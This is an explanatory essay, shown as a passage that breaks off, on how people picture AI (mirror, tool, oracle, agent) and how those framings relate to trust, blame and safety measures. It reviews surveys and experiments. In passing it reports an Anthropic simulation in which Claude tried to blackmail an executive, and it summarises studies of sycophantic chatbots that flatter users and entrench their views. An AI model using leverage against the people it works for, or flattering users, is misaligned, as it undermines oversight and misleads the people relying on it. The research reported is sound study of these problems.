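In a newer study from Türkiye, the mirror was not among the main categories. *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* (Özbay, 2026) analysed answers from 332 students aged 14 to 18, who completed almost the same unfinished sentence in November and December 2025. The most common categories were a source of knowledge, such as an encyclopedia (18.4%), a human, brain or wise person (17.8%), a teacher (12.3%) and an assistant (12.0%). One theme is called "a reflection of human intelligence", but it covers answers that compare AI to a brain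 or a growing child, so it has little to do with mirrors. The knowledge-source and teacher categories both suggest an oracle, and together they account for 31% of the answers. The students were volunteers from four schools in one city, so they do not represent Turkish teenagers in general.

Fangzhou Jin and colleagues collected 277 metaphors for AI from international postgraduates in the UK, who came from 14 regions. A mirror was among them, according to Scientific American's *Is ChatGPT a Drug?*, though the article does not give a number. One student expressed a similar idea by comparing AI to a painter who only copies the work of others. But all the students used ChatGPT-4, which required a paid subscription at the time, and they were asked how AI affected their academic writing. Their answers are therefore more about what AI did for them than about where its output comes from.

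The mirror metaphor seems to be becoming more common among scholars. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* compares metaphors used in 2024 with those in the academic literature of 2025 and lists "AI mirror" and "funhouse mirror" in the later group. "Oracle" and "crystal ball" had largely disappeared from academic writing. But the Turkish students were still comparing AI to encyclopedias and professors, so a metaphor's popularity among academics is a poor guide to what the public thinks.

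### What people think a chatbot does

Another way to look for the belief is to ask people how a chatbot produces an answer. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults this in August 2025, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the published data. Of those surveyed, 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct description, that the system guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

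In total, 72% of respondents chose a description in which the chatbot fetches existing words or passes on what a person is typing, and composes nothing itself. People who see chatbots this way have little reason to think that the machine adds anything of its own, so the belief behind the mirror metaphor may be far more common than the metaphor itself. However, respondents had to pick from a short list, and some may have guessed. The description also covers only the wording of the answers, so a respondent could still imagine a chatbot that chooses among stored answers to serve a purpose. People who think that the database holds "the exact answer" may see the chatbot as an oracle rather than a mirror.

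When the survey also asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly answered that they read huge amounts of text, and 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for writing, which is roughly how ELIZA worked. Only 28% knew how a chatbot produces an answer, so at least 11% of the sample knew how AI systems learn to write but not how they produce an answer. Some of these people may think that the system stores everything it has read and retrieves it.

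Interviews with 18 ChatGPT users had found similar ideas two years earlier. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) grouped the users by how they thought ChatGPT generates a response. Eight saw it as a "super searcher" that works out what the question means, gathers related information and combines it into a reply. Six described a single trained model that produces one word after another, and the other four had only a vague idea, which the researchers summarised as "magic". The group was too small to estimate percentages for the population, but the interviews show that people were picturing a search before the Searchlight survey offered them a database as an option.

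In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) calls such ideas folk theories, informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology. One of them, that a model is "the average of the internet", is close to the belief that AI reflects humanity. Lin points out that people, including researchers, can hold a folk theory and a technical account at the same time.

Cheng and colleagues asked each participant for only the best metaphor, so people who chose another one may still see AI as a mirror. The participant who compared AI to a hammer that can build or destroy, for example, might well have agreed that it also reflects humanity. The numbers are much higher when people only have to agree with a related statement. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, two in five respondents thought that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do.

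A survey could measure the mirror framing directly by asking separately whether a chatbot's behaviour comes from its data, its makers or its user, and whether it could come to pursue an aim that none of them gave it. Respondents who attributed all of its behaviour to those sources and ruled out such an aim would hold the mirror framing, even if they preferred a different metaphor for AI.

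## Whether describing AI differently changes what people believe

Cheng and colleagues found a link between metaphors and trust, but the metaphors may not have influenced the trust, since both could depend on something else, such as how well a chatbot had worked for people. To find out whether a description changes beliefs, researchers can randomly assign people different descriptions and measure their beliefs afterwards. Psychologists did this with metaphors for crime before anyone tried it with chatbots, and they still disagree about the results.

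### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, with the same crime statistics in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, readers of the beast version leaned more towards catching and jailing criminals, and readers of the virus version towards finding root causes, reducing poverty and improving education. These answers resembled what 28 other people had suggested for a literal beast (hunt it, then cage or kill it) and a literal virus (find the source and stop the spread).

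Four more experiments tested how this happens. A single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce the difference. Thinking of a synonym for either word before reading a report without the metaphor had no effect, so people had to connect the word with crime. In the fourth experiment, readers chose one of four topics to investigate further and tended to choose one that fitted their metaphor. This tendency disappeared in the fifth, where the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next. Readers seemed unaware of the metaphor's influence and named the statistics as the most influential part of the report. In the pair's later study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the metaphor affected even people who could not remember it.

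Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that these experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor made readers harsher or the virus metaphor made them milder. The original researchers also had not asked for readers' views beforehand, and the report contained other phrases, such as "defense systems", that could support both metaphors. Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a version that called crime "a problem" and versions without the supporting phrases. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever word the report used.

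The first three of these experiments would very probably have detected a medium-sized effect, but they had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. The researchers calculated that detecting a small effect would take at least 967 people. They made the fourth experiment large enough to do this and again found no effect.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied with three new opinion surveys and two new experiments. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) reports that public opinion on crime had shifted and that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. The shift could matter because a metaphor can't win many people over to a policy that most already support. But if the effect depends this much on existing opinion, it is hard to predict for a new subject such as AI.

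*Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, that found metaphors more persuasive than literal wording, though the effects were small and varied widely. The paper's own experiments also had mixed results. In a 310-word opinion piece, unusual metaphors improved readers' opinion of the text's quality and, through that, of the policy it argued for. In a 159-word version, the metaphors did not have this effect, but they had a different indirect effect by making the text seem novel and more enjoyable. A single word such as "mirror" would therefore probably have a small effect at most.

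### Machine, tool or companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whole descriptions of AI instead of single words. They made three videos about large language models, each less than five minutes long, with the same narrator, similar graphics and much the same account of how models learn from enormous amounts of text. Each video also had its own section, based on one of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour.

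- The machine video dealt with physical causes and explained how a model predicts the next word.
- The tool video dealt with what the system is for. It listed uses and gave tips on writing requests.
- The companion video dealt with intentions. It called language models "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

The companion video comes closest to the agent framing, although the only aims it mentions are friendly ones.

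In November 2024, 470 American adults who knew little about AI watched one of these videos or none. They then rated how capable language models were of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups according to which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
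|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Average of the three | 2.76 | 2.40 |

Judging from the published confidence intervals, the difference in the bottom row is about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change the ratings. However, all the videos made people more confident in their answers. Viewers averaged 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for people who watched nothing.

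The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so companion viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard. They drew further conclusions from the description, but they did not necessarily believe it. The instructions told viewers to answer from their earlier experience and from what they had just learned in the video, so some may have been rating the system it portrayed. Ratings for the emotional capacities, which included having intentions and free will, were also still close to the bottom of the scale, so the companion video mostly made viewers slightly less firm in rejecting them.

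In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video raised the ratings again, and the increase did not differ detectably from the first. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. According to one answer, people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, the Jamaican government has completely banned diving there, and licensed companies offer dives.

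The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's. Each group averaged between 74% and 77%, and the differences between groups could easily have arisen by chance. But the videos did affect how people treated contradictions. Participants overall agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones, while those who had watched the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%. In the statistical model, a contradiction reduced this group's odds of agreement by a further 44% compared with people who had watched no video.

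Learning how a model predicts words may have made people quicker to notice contradictions or less willing to overlook them. That would not necessarily have helped them answer correctly, because half of Theta's contradictory answers reached the correct conclusion. Across all groups, participants answered correctly about 45% of the time, whether or not Theta contradicted itself.

The second study also shows why correlations are a poor guide to how a description will affect people. Participants who gave language models higher cognitive ratings tended to agree with Theta more often. The companion video raised cognitive ratings, but its viewers agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who watched no video. Even if high ratings do cause reliance, a correlation of this strength implies that a half-point rise in ratings would increase agreement by only one or two percentage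 points, which the experiment was too small to detect.

Some participants used Theta to answer the factual questions before rating the capacities, and this seems to have weakened the effect of the companion video. Among that video's viewers, those who had already used Theta gave an average cognitive rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. Viewers of the tool video showed a similar drop. Theta was unusually bad, with three quarters of its answers wrong, contradictory or both, and a better system might have had the opposite effect.

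### The same articles in different words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, compared articles that had the same content but different wording. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans without a background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of them read three articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to buy or watch. Each article had an anthropomorphic version and a plain one. For example, the anthropomorphic version of one article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

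The researchers could make AI sound less human in a sentence by replacing a verb that people associate with humans, or by changing the grammar so that somebody was using the AI. With both changes, "AI is crafting content" becomes "AI is being used to produce content". The second change in effect replaces the agent framing with the tool framing.

A fifth group of 97 people read texts about AI's dangers in their original wording: a paper on catastrophic risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which models turned against the company using them. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

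All participants answered questions before and after reading. Hou and colleagues analysed the changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{there is an effect})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{there is no effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Inverting it gives the evidence for no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot provide. The researchers counted values above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong, and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The table gives each Bayes factor for whichever conclusion the data favour, effect or no effect. The middle column combines the two technologies.

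| Outcome | Humanlike or plain wording | Text on AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 6.7 for no effect | 4.8 for no change |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
| AI system's responsibility | 7.3 for no effect | 2.2 for no change (inconclusive) |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 for no effect | 1.5 for no change (inconclusive) |
| Replacement of human workers | 9.2 for no effect | 7.0 for no change |
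| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 for no effect | 36.9 for a change |
| Impact on society | 8.2 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |

The row on human workers combines six separate questions. Including those six, there were 13 outcomes. The evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

These results rule out moderate effects more convincingly than small ones. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one, and Hou and colleagues chose a typical size of one eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. The evidence then favoured no effect in 17 of the 26 comparisons within a single technology. When they halved the expected size, it favoured no effect in only five, and the rest were inconclusive. It did not favour an effect in any comparison under either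 assumption. The researchers acknowledge that wording may have a small influence on these opinions.

On five-point scales, the text on dangers clearly lowered readers' ratings of AI's impact on society (by 0.40 points) and their confidence in safety testing (by 0.32). Their views on jobs and on the responsibility of users and developers hardly changed.

The inconclusive result for loss of control is harder to interpret, because participants judged different statements before and after reading. The earlier statements were fairly mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. The later ones were stronger, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced systems. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to accept. It fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read about dangers, compared with 0.29 to 0.41 among those who had read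 the articles on language models and about 0.7 among those who had read the ones on recommendation systems. This suggests that the text on dangers increased concern about control, although Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Those who had read about dangers described the chatbot in humanlike terms more often afterwards. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

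### Why one study found an effect and the other did not

The most likely reason is that the companion video made claims about what a language model is, while Hou and colleagues' anthropomorphic articles only used humanlike words to explain how the technology works. Viewers who hear that a model truly cares about people can accept or reject that claim, but readers told that a model "learns" may take the word as ordinary shorthand, as when people say that a car "refuses" to start. The text on dangers also made explicit claims, and it changed opinions too.

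Video may be more persuasive than text, particularly as the companion video showed the model as a robot while the other two showed it as a box labelled "LLM". But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine and tool videos did not change people's ratings of mental capacities, and the text on dangers changed opinions without any pictures.

The two studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked about minds, the subject of their companion video, while Hou and colleagues asked about consequences, such as who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. People could come to think a model has slightly more of a mind without changing their views on these consequences. The text on dangers likewise had its clearest effects on questions close to its subject. If Hou and colleagues had asked whether AI has intentions, their humanlike wording might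 have made a difference. Neither team ran an experiment combining both kinds of description with both sets of questions, which could settle this.

### Progress or Pandora's box

Other experiments have presented AI as either progress or danger, without addressing where its behaviour comes from. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Some first read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). Average support on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2.59 in the first group and 2.41 in the second. The difference was small (0.17 standard deviations), and neither group differed significantly from people who had read no such message, whose average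 was 2.50.

The researchers also showed some participants pictures, which had no clear effect by themselves but seemed to strengthen a matching message. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful message came with pictures related to the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when the frightening message came with pictures of killer machines from films.

In a more recent German study, the effect of framing depended on how the chatbot was described. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people an article about a medical chatbot that presented AI as either progress or a risk. Presenting AI as progress raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale when the wording was neither humanlike nor machinelike. It made almost no difference when the article used machinelike wording, calling the chatbot precise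 and objective, or humanlike wording, calling it warm and empathetic. In the risk version, machinelike wording by itself raised trust by 0.48 points. This does not contradict Hou and colleagues' results, since calling a chatbot precise and objective is a claim about its quality as well as a choice of words.

In a second experiment, 868 people read about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The article's framing affected their trust in the chatbot only indirectly, by changing how afraid they were. People who read the hopeful version were less afraid, and this raised their trust by about 0.05 points. The effect may have been weak because talking to the chatbot mattered more than the article, as with Theta, or because the subject changed.

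### What carries over to the mirror

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested the effect of describing AI as a mirror. An experiment that described AI as an "echo" comes closer, but its results mainly concern blame. The effect of calling AI a mirror therefore has to be inferred from the effects of partly similar descriptions.

The machine and tool videos are the closest to a mirror video, because they too present a system without aims of its own. Neither made people rate a model's mental capacities lower than people who had watched no video did. A mirror video might not either, at least among people who know little about AI, who already give language models very low ratings for capacities such as intentions. It could still make them surer of what they already think, as all three videos did. That would matter if evidence later emerged that a model had formed a goal of its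 own, because people who are sure that a model has no aims may be less willing to reconsider.

The machine video's viewers were more cautious, but that result is harder to apply to people who see AI as a mirror. The viewers had learned how a model chooses its words, and a person can call AI a mirror without knowing that. The word "mirror" may even suggest that an answer faithfully copies something true, which would give people less reason to look for contradictions.

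Calling AI a mirror in passing probably has little effect on what people believe, judging by Hou and colleagues' results. An explicit argument that AI only returns what people put into it could have more effect, mainly on beliefs about where its behaviour comes from, but neither study measured those beliefs. If the results of the crime experiments hold up, researchers could also test whether the argument changes what people choose to investigate. Someone who hears it before learning that a model has misbehaved might look into its training data and the user's request, and never ask what the model had learned to pursue.

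All of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes of a single message. Outside experiments, people hear many, often conflicting descriptions of AI over months and years. Small effects might add up if people kept hearing the same description, or they might fade once people use the systems themselves.

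## How each framing affects trust in AI outputs

Trusting a chatbot's answer involves judging both how good the source is and how faithfully the system reproduces it. Errors at the two stages compound. If 90% of a source is right and the system reproduces 90% of it correctly, only about 81% of the answers will be right, ignoring the rare mistake that cancels another.

Suppose a woman on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain, and it replies that a few days will do no harm. The answer is dangerous because combining the two drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. Where she thinks the answer came from may affect what she checks before acting on it.

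Suppose a woman asks a chatbot a medical question that involves warfarin. If she thought the chatbot reflected what people have written, she would wonder whether its answer came from pharmacists or from strangers on a forum. If she thought it reflected her, she would reread her question to see whether it gave away the answer she wanted. If she saw it as a tool, she would look for evidence that somebody had tested it for medical use, and make sure she had mentioned the warfarin. If she saw it as an oracle, she would treat the chatbot itself as the source and have little to check except whether it understood the question.

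A user who sees a chatbot as an agent would ask what it is trying to achieve, since a system that aims to please has a reason to reassure her. If she had asked whether she could take ibuprofen, she could ask again while pretending she would rather avoid it, and see whether the answer changes. Someone who thinks chatbots reflect their users would also find this test useful. Both framings give people a reason to make such checks, but people may not make them.

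### Metaphors and trust

The metaphor survey by Cheng and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on trust among people who see AI as a mirror. After giving a metaphor for AI, participants rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that AI will produce accurate output, that it will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure to use. The researchers combined the three ratings into one trust score. Only the first statement is about outputs, so the score also reflects what people think of AI in general.

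The researchers then used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with trust when the others stay the same. Demographics, the survey month and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. The choice of metaphor explained another 3 percentage points, and how warm, competent and human-like the metaphor made AI sound explained 6 more.

The table shows the results for the clusters closest to the four framings. Each number is the difference in points from a comparison group, which seems to be participants whose metaphors fit either the animal cluster or no cluster. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences (5% level).

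| Framing | Cluster | Trust (1 to 5) | Willingness to adopt AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | mirror | −0.17* | −0.07 |
| Tool | tool | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Oracle | god | 0.16* | 0.40* |
| Oracle | library | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Oracle | teacher | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Oracle | genie | −0.02 | −0.15* |
| Agent | assistant | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Agent | robot | 0.02 | −0.07 |

People who compared AI to a mirror trusted it slightly less. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but only about 4% of the scale's range. It was much larger for people who compared AI to a thief (−0.60), while those who compared it to a brain trusted it slightly more (0.15). The mirror metaphor did not predict willingness to adopt AI, which included relying on its information, depending on its decisions and sharing feelings with it. Seeing AI as a mirror may slightly lower some people's trust in it without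 changing how much they use it.

The zeros in the table come from an analysis that included warmth and competence. When the researchers left these out, the assistant, teacher and library metaphors were all associated with more trust. People who chose these metaphors tended to describe AI as warm and competent, which accounts for the difference. The general impression a metaphor gives therefore seems to matter more than whether it frames AI as an oracle or an agent.

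None of this shows that seeing AI as a mirror lowers trust. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone might lead them both to lose trust in it and to compare it to "an echo chamber", as one participant did. Some metaphors also overlap with the ratings. The participant who wrote that AI reflects the worst of humanity had more or less answered the question about its effect on most people. The researchers acknowledge that writing down a metaphor may also have influenced the ratings that followed. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, descriptions of AI had no detectable effect on overall reliance.

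### Are machines objective?

The oracle framing is easier to accept for people who assume machines are objective. Researchers call this assumption the machine heuristic. People who use this mental shortcut reason that a machine has no feelings or favourites, so its answer must be neutral.

Surveys find low trust in AI, but they should find high trust if most people relied on this shortcut whenever they judged it. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults in March how often they could trust information generated by AI. Of these, 27% said hardly ever, 49% said only some of the time, and 21% said most or almost all of the time. Yet 51% had used AI to research a topic, and 20% had used it for medical advice.

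The Quinnipiac poll also casts doubt on how far the metaphor survey's results apply to the whole public. Older participants in the metaphor survey trusted AI more than younger ones did, but in the poll, 26% of the youngest generation (born from 1997 to 2008) trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. The two surveys asked different questions, which may explain some of the contrast, but the metaphor survey also included few people over 64, whereas Quinnipiac telephoned people at random.

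People who have little trust in AI's information may still rely on the machine heuristic, because being objective is different from being accurate. Someone may believe that a chatbot is impartial but often gets its facts wrong, and Quinnipiac's question does not measure these two beliefs separately.

In another of its questions, which comes closer, interviewers asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Few people, then, treat AI as an oracle that needs no second opinion. One of the university's computer scientists took the results as a sign of distrust, but wanting both could also be good sense, since a human and a machine may miss different things.

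People are also reluctant to let AI make decisions about others. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that, in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan or a college place, which prisoners get parole, or which patients go first for a procedure. The belief that machines are neutral ought to appeal most in decisions like these, where people worry about human prejudice.

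Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared trust in identical advice attributed to a person or a machine in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too much. They asked 801 people to imagine themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. An AI system had written every reply, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had.

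Participants trusted the replies more when they thought a person had written them. They rated the supposed human about half a point higher for capability and a full point higher for integrity, on scales from 0 to 7. This is evidence against a strong machine heuristic, at least for personal advice. But labelling the flattering reply as human or AI made no detectable difference to how far it convinced participants that they were right.

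Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. This fits the idea that perceived objectivity makes people less wary. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how objective the adviser seemed, so participants may have called it objective because they already found its advice convincing.

### Lower trust because of flawed data

Someone who thinks AI reflects humanity has a reason to distrust it wherever they distrust people, such as in hiring. *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes an experiment in which participants evaluated biased and unbiased hiring algorithms without being warned about possible bias. Those who noticed the bias had more negative views of algorithms, especially of their fairness. The bias may have lowered their opinion, but the paper raises the possibility that they noticed it because they were already sceptical.

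*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) tested something closer to the mirror framing. Participants saw more of their own biases in an algorithm's decisions than in decisions they had made themselves, and were more likely to correct the algorithm's. Carey Morewedge, one of the researchers, calls this the "algorithmic mirror effect" in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. The effect appeared even when the researchers showed participants their own ratings and falsely said that an algorithm had made them. It also persisted when participants could earn a cash bonus for judging bias the same way another participant had.

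Participants saw more racial bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, but they were equally likely to see the influence of defensible considerations in both.

When participants assessed their own ratings, only their belief about who had made them varied. They noticed their biases more easily when they believed the decisions were somebody else's, and they saw as much bias in algorithms trained on their decisions as in other people. So an algorithm seems to reveal people's biases because they judge its output as an outsider would. Someone who regarded that output as an extension of their own judgement might be as lenient with it as with themselves.

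The study measured perceived bias and corrections, not trust. But correcting a decision means relying on it less, so the result supports the idea that expecting human faults in AI can make people more careful. It does not show that they would be more careful about faults that humans do not have.

### Higher trust because the answer agrees

A system that reflects its user will often agree with them, and people tend to trust those who agree with them. In another of Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated its capability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and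 less willing to apologise or make amends.

There was no neutral version of the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect annoyance with one that condemned people's behaviour, not only a liking for one that approved of it.

Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), people called it objective as often as they did the other version. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. When a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

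*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Yet short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because those chatbots presented facts from one side.

How much somebody should learn from a chatbot's agreement depends on how often it agrees with people who are wrong. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

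$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agrees})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agrees})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. If they also side with 80% of people who are in the right (an invented figure), someone who sees a 50% chance that they are right should raise it to only about 61% when a model agrees. If the models sided with just 10% of people who are in the wrong, agreement would raise that chance to 89%. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so newer models may do better or worse.

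A person who believes that chatbots reflect their users should discount a chatbot's agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) warns that people who bring a belief to a chatbot are likely to get a validating response, and that these conversations can last for hours or even days. But someone who believes that AI reflects humanity could trust the agreement more. If the model contains what millions of people have written, its agreement may feel like theirs. Both people would call AI a mirror, so if the metaphor survey included both, their opposite effects on average trust would partly cancel out.

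People saw bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions when researchers asked them to look for it, but missed it in a chatbot that took their side, where the bias was pleasant and nobody had mentioned it. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had shifted their answers by the same amount. Knowing in general that AI reflects its users may therefore offer little protection in a particular conversation.

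### Human-like advisers

The agent framing could raise trust, because a competent agent can take over a task, or lower it, because an agent may pursue goals its user does not share. Most research examines whether people trust a machine more when it seems human, which is a different question.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was named "David" or given a numbered bot name, and wrote in a friendly or machine-like style. Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

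The friendly style made the adviser seem slightly more human, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but none of the design features had a detectable effect on trust. People who found the adviser more human trusted it more, whichever version they had seen. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who like chatbots both see them as more human and trust them more.

The paper concludes that seeming human reduces perceived risk by increasing trust, but in its figures, perceived humanness went with slightly more perceived risk overall. Each extra point of perceived humanness went with 0.22 points more trust in the adviser's competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.32 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 0.07 points. But among people with equal trust in the adviser's competence, each extra point of perceived humanness went with about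 0.15 points more perceived risk, which leaves an overall increase of 0.08 points.

The pattern depended on how much people knew about finance. Among those who knew little, the reduction through trust was larger and the direct increase was too small to distinguish from zero. An adviser that seems human may therefore reassure novices more easily. Among those who knew a lot, the direct increase was larger than the reduction.

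Giving an adviser the name David instead of a number does not make it more of an agent, so these results provide little evidence about people who believe that AI has goals. Their trust presumably depends on what they think those goals are. Testing this would require an experiment that keeps the adviser's tone the same and varies what people learn about its aims, for example by telling some that its training rewarded it for selling the bank's own funds.

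### How much trust different models deserve

All of these studies ask how much people trust AI, but how much trust is justified varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in several fields, including health and law. It also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{unattempted}}$$

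The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at particular settings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79% of questions correctly at its highest setting. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or incomplete. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, is therefore roughly 57%.

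A user sees only the answers a model gives. When Fable 5.2 gives a full answer in this test, it is right about 87% of the time. A model that answered only 60% of the questions correctly (an invented figure) but had a hallucination rate of 4% would be right about 97% of the time when it answered, though it would decline far more questions. Everyday questions are probably easier for both, since Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models already answered correctly.

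Someone who sees AI as a mirror of humanity might expect the major models to be about equally trustworthy, because they learn from much of the same public text. Someone who sees AI in general as an oracle might expect the same. But the gap between 4% and 57% probably depends more on how companies train their models to respond when they don't know the answer. That training could determine whether the woman with the warfarin gets a confident guess or a suggestion to ask her pharmacist. She is most likely to look up figures like these if she sees the chatbot as a tool, because people are used to products that come with test results.

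## Whom people blame and which safety measures they want

People who disagree about where a chatbot's harmful advice came from, as in the almond cake example, will probably also disagree about who is to blame and what should change. Researchers have tested only some of the links between the cause people believe in and the remedy they want.

| Framing | Where the fault seems to lie | Measures that would address it | Evidence for the link |
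|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Training data, and the society or company behind it | Better data, audits for bias, social reform | Experiments on beliefs about harm, with no published results on measures |
| Tool | The user | Training and rules for users | Interviews |
| Oracle | Wrong or missing knowledge | Accuracy checks | Mostly inferred |
| Agent | The system's aims and its freedom to act | Containment, shutdown, limits on autonomy | Experiments on blame, but not on measures |

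Containment means running a system where it cannot reach other computers. A limit on autonomy might require a person to approve every payment the system makes. How people see AI is only loosely linked to which measures they want, since somebody who thinks a hiring system mirrors old prejudices may also want to shut it down.

### Bad users and bad data

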